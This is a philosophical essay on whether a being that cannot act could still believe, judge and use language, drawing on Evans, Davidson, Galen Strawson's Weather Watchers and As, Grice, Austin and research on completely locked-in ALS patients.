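The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a rat much like Ramsey's chicken, in an argument that Wright (1986) reports and expands in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. Evans thought we shouldn't say that a rat believes a food is poisonous because it avoids the food after being sick from it, though we might casually say so. A person with that belief might avoid the food, keep it from their family or feed it to them, take a little more each day to build up resistance, or take a large dose to commit suicide. In Evans's phrase, the person's belief is at the service of many projects, while the rat's state serves only one. On this view, saying that the rat believes something adds nothing to saying that the food once made it ill and that it now avoids it. Wright says we would have a reason to talk of belief if the rat started to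 move the food to a rival's feeding place and slipped some into the experimenter's tea.

Evans objects to the rat's state because it is inflexible. The rooted being's state for rain can be flexible even though, unlike the rat's, it serves no project, because action is only one way for a state to be flexible. As Wright reports the argument, beliefs also help to produce other beliefs. When the being registers rain, it may come to expect that the ground will be wet, that the farmers will go indoors and that the tractor will leave deep tracks. If it has also noticed that the farmers are wearing waterproofs, it may expect them to stay out. What it concludes from the rain depends on what else it takes to be so, just as what Jay does about the party depends on what else he believes and wants. The reduction that worked for the rat therefore fails here, because no single response sums up what the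 state does.

John Campbell objected to Evans that some human knowledge, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*, also serves few projects. Wright answers that someone who knows the plot can still assent to a remark about it, lie about it, deny it sarcastically or keep quiet, depending on what they want. The being can do none of these on purpose, so Wright's answer doesn't apply to it. But it is odd to think that knowing the plot consists in being able to do such things. The reader's expectations about the next chapter seem at least as good a sign of that knowledge.

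Evans was mainly interested in what speakers know about words. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. A speaker might have learned the 100 sentences separately, or might have 20 states, one for each word, and use two of them to understand each sentence. Evidence could decide between these possibilities. A speaker with 20 states would understand new combinations of familiar words, and if they forgot one name, they would lose all ten sentences that contain it. Evans concluded that such a state isn't a belief about the word, because its only use is to help the speaker understand sentences. So even on his strict account of belief, a large part of knowing a language needs no desires. The being could have the states for "door" and "red" just as the farmers do. The difficulty for the being is with complete sentences, because each state is a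 disposition to *judge* what would make a sentence true, and a judgement looks very like a belief.

### Truth as what makes actions succeed

Success semantics turns Ramsey's remark about the chicken into a general theory of what beliefs are about. J. T. Whyte gave it this name in 1990. On his account, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires that help to cause them. Written as a formula, with B for the belief and p for a possible state of affairs:

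B is true if and only if p = for every desire D and action A, if B and D would together cause A, then p guarantees that A fulfils D

Someone who wants milk and believes that the shop is open walks to the shop. If they want to return a faulty kettle and have the same belief, they take the kettle there. Both trips succeed if the shop is open, provided their other beliefs are true, for instance that the shop sells milk and accepts returns. A more demanding condition, such as that the shop is open and it is Tuesday, would also guarantee success. So p has to be the least demanding condition that guarantees success.

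A farmer's daughter once counted the bricks in the chimney and believes that their number is odd, but she has never acted on this belief and never will. If the formula covered only actions that people actually perform, p would have no actions to guarantee, and every condition would pass the test. The least demanding condition is one that holds whatever happens, such as that 2 + 2 = 4. Her belief would then be true however many bricks there were, which is absurd.

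The word "would" is meant to prevent this. If someone offered her money for the right answer, she would say "odd", and she would get the money only if the number was odd. The theory can therefore handle idle beliefs in people who act, but not the rooted being. No bet or reward would get the being to do anything, so any condition again satisfies the formula.

If training favours the being's state for its predictions, that state can have a truth condition without serving a goal. The formula can allow for this if we replace "A fulfils D" with "the being's next sensations match what it was set to receive". However, a truth condition based on prediction is perhaps vaguer than one based on action. Many conditions, such as a sprinkler, could produce the same sensations as rain, while a farmer who wants to fill a reservoir needs actual rain.

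### Davidson on error and interpretation

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued on different grounds for the stronger conclusion that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have beliefs. He thought that believing something requires understanding that one could be mistaken, and so grasping the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. To interpret other people, we need the idea that someone can hold a sentence true when it is false. When a farmer says "It's raining" on a dry day, for example, a listener has to decide whether the farmer is wrong about the weather or means something else by the words. Davidson thought that only interpretation forces us to have the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

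In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson used surprise to support the first step. Someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thought that surprise requires being aware that one's belief was false. On this view, a dog that barks at the foot of an oak after the cat has moved to another tree would not have a false belief about the cat.

Many readers find this too demanding. The dog seems to have made a mistake even if it has never thought about mistakes, and young infants stare longer at events that go against what they have seen before. A creature's expectations can be upset without the creature thinking about them.

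Even if Davidson is right, he requires the rooted being to interpret people. Action matters indirectly, because to interpret the farmers the being must work out what they want as well as what they believe, but recognising wants in others is not the same as having them. The being also has plenty of chances to notice error. If a farmer says "rain" when sprinkler water is running down the window, and the being can see blue sky behind it, the being has all it needs to conclude that the farmer is mistaken.

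Davidson later added that interaction fixes what a thought is about. When a child says "table" at the sight of a table, the cause of the word could be the table, the light from it or the activity in the child's eyes. A teacher who responds to both the table and the child's response picks out the table as the cause they share. Davidson called this triangulation, after the way surveyors find a distance by taking sightings from two points. He wrote that if he were "bolted to the earth", he could tell the direction of many objects but not how far away they were.

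He meant this as an analogy, but it describes the rooted being exactly. His point, however, was that the second sighting can come from a second creature. The farmers and the being both respond to the rain, and the being also responds when the farmers correct its labels. This exchange doesn't obviously require the being to respond on purpose. Two involuntary responders can pick out a common cause as well as two purposeful ones can, so the claim that interaction between thinkers has to be an exchange of actions would need a separate argument.

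### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson attacks the link between mind and action. His targets include the motivational theory of desire, which *Defending the motivational theory of desire* initially formulates as the view that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. His counterexample is the Weather Watchers, rooted creatures with sensations, emotions, and beliefs and desires about the local weather. They understand that they live in an objective, spatial world. A watcher can hope for sun and be disappointed by a cloud. But they have no means of behaving, and Strawson adds that they "are not even disposed to behave in any way".

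The stipulation that the Weather Watchers have no dispositions to act sets them apart from paralysed people. Milligan points out that paralysed people still have such dispositions and are frustrated partly because they can't act on them. One could object that the Weather Watchers have them too, because they would act if they had muscles. Strawson answers that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning its owner into an agent. Otherwise, in Milligan's example, a heap of the chemicals in an opera-goer's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, since it would applaud if someone organised it into the opera-goer. This answer also rules out Ramsey's comparison with arsenic, because arsenic only has to be eaten to kill somebody and is the same substance before and after.

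Milligan agrees with Strawson about desire but wants to tighten the restriction. If we count what Gandhi would have done had he come to think murder desirable, then he was disposed to commit murder. So Milligan also excludes changes in what an agent thinks desirable and in which acts the agent thinks would help. The first exclusion is reasonable, but the second seems too strict. The farmer's daughter would say "odd" for money only after learning that it would win her some, but most of us would want to count her as already disposed to do so.

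Milligan's own examples are wishes that no action could help fulfil. A man whose friend has published a theory about a substance on a distant planet may sincerely want the theory to be true, for his friend's sake, without being disposed to do anything about it. The example is persuasive, but the man has many other dispositions, so it doesn't show that a creature could have desires and no dispositions at all. Milligan also admits that deep desires we can't satisfy, such as a bereaved person's longing, may always bring a disposition to do something, however useless. This makes the Weather Watchers harder to defend as an example, because they are supposed to care deeply about the weather.

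Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, grants that Strawson has shown that wanting isn't a disposition to act, but disputes Strawson's view that desire is closely tied to pleasure and displeasure. He uses Strawson's own method to separate wanting from pleasure, imagining Disaffected Weather Watchers who still set standards for the weather and note when it meets them, but no longer feel anything about the result. Humans have wants like this. A cleaner who knocks at an office door may want to empty the bin without looking forward to it or suffering at the thought of a full one. For Roughley, to want something is to have an attitude that one could express with "Let it be the case that ...".

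Others deny that Strawson's Weather Watchers want anything. According to a blog post, Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker hold that desire requires something one can do: a creature desires a thing only if there is at least one kind of act that it doesn't think useless for bringing that thing about. This condition doesn't exclude a watcher that had never thought about acts at all, because it would not think any of them useless. The blogger thinks the Weather Watchers could have desires, but that nobody would ever have a reason to ascribe any to them, because we ascribe desires to explain what creatures do.

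If Strawson is right in this dispute, the Weather Watchers show that beliefs don't require action. But they still have wishes, so they don't show that beliefs can exist without aims. Roughley goes further, arguing that nobody can want something to be the case without a conception of things being the case, so wanting depends on believing, while the reverse is arguably not true. If so, we could take away the Weather Watchers' standards as well as their pleasure, and leave creatures that only register that it is raining and that the clouds are moving east.

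The thought experiment gives less help in deciding whether these states would still be beliefs, because the description can simply assert that they are. Strawson, in *‘Mental’*, another chapter of the same book, offers a criterion that doesn't mention action. He imagines a machine with a round hole and a square hole, through which round and square pieces drop into separate boxes. It sorts shapes, as we do, but its ability isn't mental. Strawson explains this by saying that only a being capable of experience has mental properties. By this test the rooted being can have beliefs because there is something it is like for it to see rain. But Strawson says he is expounding an intuition, not offering an argument, and anyone who begins from Ramsey or Evans is unlikely to share it.

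A middle position treats belief as a set of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways (Owens 2014). *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions that we associate with it, and adds that nobody could list them all. The rooted being has the dispositions to think and perhaps to feel, but not those to act. It might expect puddles, be surprised at dry ground and draw the right conclusions, yet never reach for an umbrella. On a cluster theory, there may be no plain answer to whether it believes that it is raining, though it has more of what belief involves than Evans's rat, which has little besides the avoidance.

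### Whether judging is something people do

A cluster theory makes it easier to question the first premise as well. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they weren't. He thinks such a person judges that the races are equal but is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that someone can also believe a thing without being disposed to judge it. If a sincere remark can express a judgement that isn't backed by a settled belief, then the rooted being may need only to judge that it is raining, and such a judgement is a passing event that needn't guide behaviour.

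But judging might itself be an action. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that judging, deciding, calculating and reasoning are all actions. If so, a being that cannot act purposefully could not judge anything, and the argument that it could not describe what it perceives would succeed without any claim about desires.

Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, takes the opposite view. He counts preparing to think as an action, but not the judgement that follows. Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, quotes his remark that even the step from reasons to a decision is reflex, though "distinctively rational reflex". Strawson argues partly from introspection. He finds that thoughts strike him, and that even when he reasons on purpose, the conclusion seems to arrive by itself.

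Seli disputes both this evidence and the accompanying argument, suspecting that people who already believe conclusions aren't actions may feel passive because of that belief. Seli cites an experiment by Lynn and colleagues (2014), who had people read essays against free will before performing a task. People normally perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, but those who had read the essays shortened it less. Seli admits that the task involved bodily actions, so the experiment supports his suspicion about thinking only by analogy.

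Seli's other objection is about the control that Strawson says we lack over our conclusions. We start many things and leave them to run, and we still count the result as our doing. Someone dividing 1,216 by 8 doesn't know in advance that the answer will be 152. If they had to know the answer to control the calculation, there would be no reason to calculate. Seli concludes that Strawson demands a kind of control that even his own examples of mental action lack.

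This is a fair criticism of Strawson's general claim, but it has little bearing on the rooted being. Seli defends the agency of deliberate thinking. He groups judgements and ideas that simply come to us with sensations and urges, as things that typically don't feel like actions. "It's raining" is usually a judgement of this sort, since a person who feels drops on their face doesn't first decide to find out about the weather. If lacking mental action limits what the being can believe, it limits beliefs that take work, such as how many apples there are on a large tree, and not the ones the being needs for "rain" and "red".

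### Brandom on asserting without planning

Even an involuntary judgement might count as a judgement only in someone who reasons about what to do. Brandom's work bears on this because he explains belief through the practice of making claims and asking for reasons. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), to assert something is to take on a commitment. The speaker may have to defend the claim, and others may rely on it and draw conclusions from it. Brandom explains asserting and inferring first, then turns to practical reasoning in the next chapter, where he uses commitment to a claim as the model for commitment to do something. Ramsey takes the reverse approach, starting from action and explaining belief through it.

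Wittgenstein described builders whose whole language consists of orders such as "Slab!", which an assistant obeys by bringing a slab. The builders act purposefully, but Brandom also denies that they have a language, because none of them can claim that anything is so. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he argues that any language game people could play without playing any other must include asserting and inferring.

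This order of explanation suggests that a community could make claims and draw conclusions from them without reasoning about what to do. But it doesn't show that the rooted being could make claims, because Brandom regards asserting as itself something people do, and a speaker who takes on a commitment has to be able to answer a challenge to it. The being might do this in a way if "clouds" and "wet leaves" formed on its bark whenever a farmer asked "Why?", but whether it would be giving reasons or only showing them is again the question about agency. The later book makes the dependence on action more explicit by treating the skilful handling of objects, in which a creature acts, perceives the result and adjusts, as the most basic way of being directed at them. So on Brandom's account a speaker has to be able to act, even if it may not need to plan.

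### Patients who cannot move at all

People with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) come closer to the rooted being than any other group. The disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Many patients who live long enough on a ventilator can move only their eyes, and a few eventually lose even that, a condition called the completely locked-in state.

The German psychologist Niels Birbaumer spent years trying to give such patients a way to communicate through brain signals. In 2008 he and Andrea Kübler reviewed 35 severely paralysed patients, 29 of them with ALS, whom researchers had trained to control a computer in this way. Patients who still had some movement could learn to do it, and how paralysed they were made no clear difference. None of the seven completely locked-in patients managed even to answer yes or no.

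Birbaumer and his colleagues suggested that goal-directed thinking dies out in people who are completely paralysed. People and animals gradually stop doing things that bring no results. Nothing a completely paralysed person wants or intends ever has an effect, so on this hypothesis wanting and intending fade away too. The researchers also pointed to rats that were paralysed with curare and kept alive on ventilators, which failed to learn to change their heart rate for a reward. They thought that hearing and understanding might survive, since some completely paralysed patients' brains still responded to sounds and words. If this were right, there would be people who understood what others said about the weather but had no aims. A follower of Ramsey would have to say that their beliefs had faded along with their aims, while Strawson would say that they had become Weather Watchers, or something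 even more passive.

Birbaumer himself helped produce the best evidence against the hypothesis. In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues described a man in his thirties with ALS who had lost reliable control of his eyes. Surgeons placed two arrays of 64 electrodes each in the areas of his brain that control movement. For almost three months the team asked him to imagine movements and got no usable signal. Then they let him hear a tone that rose and fell with the activity of his brain cells, and he learned to raise it for "yes" and lower it for "no". A computer read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he chose among them at about one letter a minute. He produced intelligible text on 44 of the 107 days he tried to spell freely. He asked for goulash soup and for loud music by the band Tool, and told his son that he loved him.

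This man clearly still had goals and used language to pursue them. But he had lost his eye movements only shortly before the operation, so his aims had had little time to fade, and Birbaumer's hypothesis might still hold for someone who had spent years in that state. The result also rests on one patient. An earlier paper by Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues reported yes and no answers from four completely locked-in patients, but *PLOS Biology* retracted it in 2019 after the German Research Foundation found scientific misconduct. Both men disputed the finding.

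Later work suggests a different reason why these patients so often fail. In 2024 Mariska Vansteensel and colleagues reported on a woman with ALS who had used a brain implant at home for about seven years. She relied on it more as her eye movements became less dependable, but eventually her control of it declined too, and scans showed that her brain had shrunk. The disease may have weakened her signals by destroying the tissue that produced them, even if she still wanted to communicate. The seven patients in the 2008 review may have failed for the same reason, in which case their failure is no evidence that they had stopped wanting anything.

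## Whether saying something requires intending to say it

The man with ALS who spelled out a request for goulash soup was clearly saying something, and doing so on purpose. It is less clear whether the rooted being says anything. Even if its belief that it is raining causes "rain" to form on its bark, it may not be saying that it is raining unless it intends the word to tell somebody something. Similarly, a person who blushes from embarrassment isn't saying that they are embarrassed.

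### Grice on meaning something

In *Meaning* (1957), the British philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two ways in which things mean something. Spots can mean measles, and three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but the rings can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice called the spots' meaning natural and the rings' nonnatural, and he tried to explain nonnatural meaning in terms of what people intend.

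Suppose a farmer wants his wife, who is indoors, to believe it is raining, so he leaves his wet coat on a chair for her to find. He intends her to form a belief, but he hasn't told her anything, and she need not realise that he left the coat there on purpose. In Grice's own example, someone leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder to mislead a detective. Grice therefore added that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise this intention.

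This is still not enough. The farmer could hold the dripping coat up in front of his wife, so that she sees he wants her to know about the rain. But the coat would have convinced her just as well if she had come across it by accident. If he draws raindrops in the dust on the window instead, she will learn about the weather only if she takes the drawing as meant to inform her and not as a doodle. The farmer who draws the raindrops has three intentions:

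1. that his wife should believe that it is raining;
2. that she should recognise that he intends her to believe this;
3. that her recognising it should be part of her reason for believing it.

Saying "It's raining" works like the drawing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that Grice hoped to explain what a sentence means in general in terms of what people mean when they utter it on particular occasions, and to explain what they mean in terms of what they intend.

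On this account every speaker is a fairly sophisticated agent with aims about other people's beliefs. Grice didn't think speakers normally plan their remarks, but he pointed out that we judge what people mean in much the same way as we judge what they are trying to do. We know that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump, just as we know why a man with a cigarette in his mouth is feeling in his pocket. Grice concluded that linguistic intentions are very much like other intentions.

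Grice also required the intended effect to be the sort of thing the audience can control. If a man blushed whenever he recognised that a special grunt was meant to make him blush, Grice would deny that the grunt meant anything. Belief passes this test, he thought, because people can refuse to believe what they hear. The rooted being presumably can't refuse on purpose, so it might not even be a proper audience for the farmers.

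The word on the bark fits neither of Grice's kinds of meaning. The being doesn't intend the word, so it means nothing by it in the nonnatural sense. But "rain" can appear when a farmer turns on the sprinkler and be false, which natural meaning does not allow. In Grice's example of a traffic light, red means that traffic must stop, although it would be odd to say that anybody in particular means this each time the light changes. He thought the light's meaning still involves some reference to somebody's intentions. The farmers' intentions could give "rain" its meaning in a similar way, though nobody set the being up to report the weather.

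Grice's conditions may be too demanding even for ordinary speakers. In *Meaning and Speech Acts*, Rumfitt discusses the Birmingham Six, Irishmen whom a court wrongly convicted of bombing two pubs in 1974. Two of them had failed a test that the police took as proof they had handled explosives. Rumfitt imagines one of the suspects saying under interrogation that he had played no part in planting the bombs. The suspect could see that he had no chance of convincing the police, and nobody can intend what they see no chance of achieving, so he didn't intend to convince them. But he still told them he had played no part. Rumfitt proposes that telling someone something is offering them an assurance that it is true, and so becoming answerable to them if it isn't. A speaker can do this without expecting anyone to accept the assurance. But offering an assurance is an action, so the rooted being can't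 meet Rumfitt's condition either.

### What a speaker does with words

The verb "say" covers several acts that usually happen together. Austin distinguishes three of them in *How To Do Things with Words*. A phonetic act is making certain noises. A phatic act is making those noises as words of a language, so a monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not performed one. A rhetic act is using words with a definite sense and reference. Someone who reads out a Latin sentence without understanding it performs a phatic act but not a rhetic one. We can report that the reader said "Hodie pluit", but not that the reader said that it is raining today.

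Together these make up what Austin calls a locutionary act, or saying something in the full, normal sense. In saying something, a speaker usually also does something else, such as warning, promising or asserting, which he calls an illocutionary act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A listener can know what the words mean without knowing which of these the speaker is making.

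The letters on the bark are more plausibly an English word than the monkey's noise is, because the being learned them from people who speak English. If it also understands "rain", it comes closer to saying something than the reader of Latin does. It most clearly lacks the illocutionary part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has made no promise. Presumably, a sleeper who mumbles "It's raining" has made no assertion either.

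However, according to the same article, a person can say something true without asserting anything. For example, someone testing a microphone in a windowless room might say "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside. If the article is right, the word on the bark could truly describe the weather even though nobody has put it forward as true.

Austin might not have agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin* attributes to him the view that judgements of truth and falsity most naturally apply to illocutionary acts, while words merely uttered with a certain meaning typically go wrong by being vague or obscure, not by being false. This fits ordinary conversation, where we rarely ask whether a microphone test was true. But if the test sentence is about the weather, anyone can check whether it is true by looking outside. Although Austin calls every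 level of speech an "act", he admits that "doing something" is a very vague expression, so his terms alone don't show that each level requires a purpose.

### Belief and its audience

Even if the being doesn't assert that it is raining, it might express a belief that it is. P. F. Strawson argued in his Oxford inaugural lecture, "Meaning and Truth" (1969), that even the notion of expressing a belief depends on communication. The lecture concerns a dispute between those who explain meaning by speakers' intentions, as Grice did, and those who explain it by rules that determine when each sentence is true.

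He granted that to know what a sentence means is to know when someone who utters it says something true. But that leaves open what it is to say something true. He thought someone does so if things are as anyone who believed what they said would take them to be. Because this account relies on belief, a theory of meaning must also explain what it is to express a belief. He thought any such explanation would end up referring to an audience. He considered a theory on which people spoke mainly to express their beliefs, and only incidentally to communicate them, "too perverse and arbitrary" to accept.

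An obvious objection is that people sometimes express beliefs to nobody, as when they mutter to themselves. P. F. Strawson replied that we can't take the idea of expressing a belief to an audience, subtract the audience, and assume that the remainder makes sense by itself. He called this a "bogus arithmetic of concepts". A person practising serves on an empty tennis court is really serving, but only because there is a game that people play against opponents. Muttering might depend on conversation in the same way. Rumfitt gives this some support by pointing out that people who keep private diaries write partly for their future selves. He adds that the meaning of "you" can't be explained without mentioning communication, whereas he knows of no word that people can use only when they aren't communicating.

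Rumfitt still finds the argument far too quick. If telling is assuring someone that something is true, then telling already involves the notion of truth, which need not be explained through the expression of belief. He also points out that we easily understand "It is raining but no one is asserting that it is raining", though it would make no sense to assert it. This suggests that a sentence doesn't get its meaning from the assertions people could make with it.

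P. F. Strawson admitted that his warning about arithmetic didn't prove that expressing a belief depends on an audience. It showed only that anyone who thinks otherwise must give an intelligible account of how a belief could be expressed without one, as his son Galen later did.

### The As, who voice their thoughts

Galen Strawson wrote "Language without communication intention" in 1981, revised it in 1986 and published it in 2018. He calls it more a story than an argument. It describes the As, who look human and seem to think in eighteenth-century English. Thoughts simply occur to them, as many thoughts do to us. Now and then an A involuntarily says a sentence that expresses its current thought. The others can't help understanding the sentence, and they take it to mean what the speaker takes it to mean. No A has ever intended to tell anyone anything, because the As don't control the mechanism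 that produces their speech and the idea of telling someone something has never occurred to them.

Their talk is still useful. When one A emits "There are mushrooms at the foot of the hill", another takes a basket there and fills it. The As can rely on each other's sentences without needing a desire to be truthful, because the mechanism produces only sentences they believe, and most of what they believe is true. The As have no questions, but if one of them emits "I wonder whether there are any mushrooms", another nearby tends to emit an answer.

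Strawson calls this communication in a narrow sense. Its conditions are that the hearers regularly get true information from the sounds, that they do so because they take the sounds as sentences they understand, and that they take those sentences to mean the same as the speaker does. He contrasts the As with birds that react to warning cries.

Animal calls may come closer to narrow communication than this contrast suggests. Rumfitt describes an experiment in which researchers played recordings to Diana monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards and eagles. After hearing a leopard alarm, the monkeys were much less alarmed by a leopard's growl five minutes later than by an eagle's screech. The call had apparently led them to expect a leopard. But even if the monkeys get information from the call, nothing suggests that they hear it as a sentence.

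In Strawson's account, hearing "Grass is green" as a sentence means taking "grass" to stand for a stuff and "green" for a quality, and taking the two as combined to represent grass as being green. He accepts that fully understanding language probably also requires negation. But he thinks that a person who took sounds as words and never as sentences would still have a genuine, if limited, understanding of language. The rooted being would need only this limited understanding for its words "red" and "rain".

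Strawson uses the term "semantic attitude" for a disposition to take sounds or marks as words and sentences that one understands. He argues that such attitudes don't depend on any idea of communicating. When a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French listen to the news in French, their experiences differ greatly, because the Frenchman involuntarily understands what he hears. Strawson also imagines a man with brain damage who has lost all idea of one person trying to tell another something, but can still read science textbooks and learn from them.

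This seems possible. But the man learned to read before his injury, so his case shows at most that understanding could outlast the idea of communicating. Strawson says that autistic people provide real cases of understanding without a clear sense of other people's intentions to communicate, but he cites no studies, and the claim is too sweeping to be strong evidence without them. Strawson needs learners who never had the idea of communicating, so he imagines that the As have children.

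### How the As' children learn

The As' children are born without language. Adults become talkative around infants and produce simple sentences about things nearby, then gradually more complicated ones. The children have a strong, involuntary tendency to imitate. They notice the same features of their surroundings as adults do, and they associate sounds with the features that regularly accompany them. Strawson adds that the adults might involuntarily turn or gesture towards whatever they are describing. This would direct the children's attention even if they didn't see it as pointing. The children begin to produce sentences, and make fewer mistakes as they hear more.

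These children have an easier task than human infants, whose parents sometimes talk about things that aren't in view. They could do much of this learning by counting which words go with which things, as simple programs do. But the success of those programs doesn't show that a link between "mushroom" and mushrooms would ever become an understanding of the word. Strawson says only that the children naturally come to take the sounds to represent things. He doesn't explain how this happens, though it is the most important step in the process.

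Sellars thought that learners could do without acting on rules only if their trainers acted on them. The case of the As goes further, because nobody teaches their children on purpose. Strawson asks why a human teenager should share the meanings of older speakers more truly than a teenage A does. Both have their semantic attitudes because of the sentences they have heard, so neither agrees with their elders by fluke. One possible answer is that a human speaker who notices a misunderstanding can try again, while an A has to wait for a better sentence to come out. But this would make human agreement more reliable, not different in kind.

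Strawson doesn't think the As need children to have a language. If the first As had been immortal and sterile, their exchanges could have been the same. And if they had waited two hundred years before having children, it would be strange to say that their language began only then.

### Sounds from a source that understands nothing

The Bs behave exactly as the As do but have no experiences at all. When a B produces the sounds "Jack is drowning down by Two-Plank Bridge", others run to the bridge and pull Jack out. Visiting linguists could work out a grammar and a dictionary for the Bs' sounds, and could settle there and raise their children to speak the "language". Strawson supposes that every serious team of linguists would eventually arrive at equivalent translations. He still denies that "Jack" refers to Jack when a B produces it. On his view, the Bs understand nothing and so have no semantic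 attitudes, which means they don't take their sounds to mean anything that a translation could match.

Strawson then adds the Cs to the Bs' world. They come into existence by chance as exact copies of linguists who have just become fluent in the Bs' "language", with false memories of Earth. He takes away their Portuguese, their ability to make sounds and even their spontaneous thoughts, so they can only listen to the Bs and involuntarily understand what they hear. He thinks the Bs' sounds remain meaningless even with this audience, because what "Jack is drowning" means in the Bs' language would have to depend on how the Bs take it.

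Strawson makes the same point with a star whose radio pulses happen to spell out *King Lear* in Morse code, with every word backwards. Listeners might learn to read it easily, but nothing would make "gnik" mean "king", because no understanding went into producing the signal. By contrast, a recorded reading that kept playing after everyone had died would still consist of sentences, because somebody who understood them helped to produce them.

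Strawson imagines the Ds, silent villagers who have semantic attitudes but never voice their thoughts. An object with no experiences sits in the middle of their village and emits sounds that they take as sentences and act on. By sheer luck, the sentences are nearly always true and useful. Strawson says that the Ds may not have a language, but that linguistic meaning does exist in their village in an important respect.

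Strawson's verdicts on the Cs and the Ds seem to conflict, since both groups are listening to something that understands nothing. He can reconcile them by distinguishing what the sounds mean in a language of the Bs from what they mean to the listeners. But then the Bs' sounds should mean something to the Cs too, just as the object's sounds mean something to the Ds. Strawson acknowledges that some readers will think he has fallen for the bogus arithmetic his father warned about. It might be impossible to understand sentences that nobody has ever said, just as it is impossible to return a serve in a world without tennis.

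From these cases he concludes that semantic attitudes, not communication intentions, are basic to linguistic meaning. He also gives a shorter argument. A descriptive sentence's meaning involves the conditions under which it is true, and only something that represents the world can be true or false. The sound "grass" doesn't resemble grass, so it can represent grass only *for* someone who takes it that way. So what sounds mean to a being comes first, whether or not the being ever means anything by them.

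### Taking away the rest of the action

Strawson was arguing about communication intentions, and the As show much less about agency as a whole, because they are purposive agents in everything but speech. They want food and warmth, and their sentences help them get both. Their actions also give them evidence that they understand each other. When one A emits the sentence about mushrooms, it can see another take a basket to the hill. A follower of Grice could say that the As' other purposes help keep their use of words consistent, as communication intentions do for us.

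The Cs do nothing on purpose, so if they are possible, a being can understand sentences without any current agency. But they are copies of people who had been agents, and they never describe anything. The Ds also understand without speaking, but they act on what they hear.

The best test is in one of Strawson's notes, where he retells the story without any intentional action. Observers stand in a circle around the top of a hill, thinking in sixteenth-century Dutch. Crowds are building the Tower of Babel on the plain below, and each observer can see only part of the plain. One observer watches an ox-drawn cart disappear from the left side of its view, then hears its left-hand neighbour say that such a cart has appeared on the right of its own view. From many involuntary remarks like this, each observer builds a picture of the whole plain.

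These observers describe things and inform each other, and their descriptions can be wrong. On the hill, an observer's remark leads its neighbour to expect a cart, and the expectation is wrong if no cart comes. In the field of a hundred rooted beings, by contrast, nothing happened in one being when "rain" appeared on another's bark. Strawson doesn't say how the observers learned Dutch, but an infant who stood beside an adult and saw the same part of the plain could learn as the As' children do, and nothing in that process seems to require a purpose.

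The story still stipulates that the observers understand. Someone who thinks understanding requires action will say they only seem to themselves to understand, and Strawson accepts that an experience of understanding can be mistaken, just as a person can seem to see a pink elephant that isn't there. He thinks the As' experience is accurate because they agree about what their sentences mean. The observers agree about this too, and their words also fit what they go on to see. This seems a good reason to accept that they understand a word like "cart", but it is a weaker reason to accept that they understand "laden", because they have never lifted anything.

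If Strawson's Weather Watchers were also silent, nobody could tell from outside that they understood anything. He describes a similar creature, which cannot move but watches the weather and hopes for rain, and he accepts that no one could ever know it had a mental life. He calls it a prejudice to think this makes the creature impossible. He is right that something can exist without leaving evidence, but a case with no possible evidence gives us little help in deciding whether its description is coherent.

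The As' language is also limited, since it may contain only statements and their negations. Strawson concedes that understanding questions and orders probably requires grasping communication intentions, but he sees no reason why every language must include them. Their absence doesn't limit what the As can describe, since questions and orders don't describe. However, it leaves doubt about whether the As ever assert anything. A human speaker who puts a sentence forward as true could have offered it as a joke, a guess or a lie, and the As can do none of these things on purpose. Strawson considers the suggestion that linguistic competence requires understanding that lying is possible, and replies that this may be a deep truth about human beings but isn't one about competence as such.

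His reply is reasonable as far as competence goes, but asserting and telling may require more. Rumfitt notes that if John tells him where Sarah is and is wrong, he can complain *to* John, while an eavesdropper can only complain *about* him. When an A emits a false sentence about mushrooms, the others are in the eavesdropper's position. They can stop relying on that A, but it gave them no assurance that the sentence was true. So the As and the observers on the hill can describe things to each other without telling each other anything in Rumfitt's sense.

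### Whether experience is necessary

The As don't support the idea that machines without experience could understand language. Strawson invented the Bs to rule this out. He compares them to pocket calculators, which understand nothing, and thinks no amount of extra complexity would change that. Giving the Bs sensations of colour and sound wouldn't be enough either, because these might have nothing to do with whatever makes the Bs seem to understand. Strawson's account therefore drops the intention to communicate as a condition on meaning but keeps a condition about experience, which may be just as hard for a machine to meet.

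Strawson's opponents, whom he calls "No-experience-is-necessary" theorists, would say that the Bs do understand. The Bs go to the right bridge and pull out the right man, and it seems they would pass any further test. These theorists could define semantic attitudes by how a being responds to sentences, and the Bs would then have as many as the As. Strawson answers that a being's responses are only evidence of understanding, and that what we could find out about the Bs doesn't settle what is true of them.

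This is a fair answer to anyone who argues that a difference nobody could detect must be unreal, but it doesn't explain what experience contributes. Strawson concedes that this is very unclear, and he calls the connection between experience and understanding "elusive". He relies on comparing understanding with seeing and hearing, which beings without experience could also appear to do. But his opponents can accept that nothing looks like anything to a B and still ask why understanding the word "bridge" should be like seeing a bridge.

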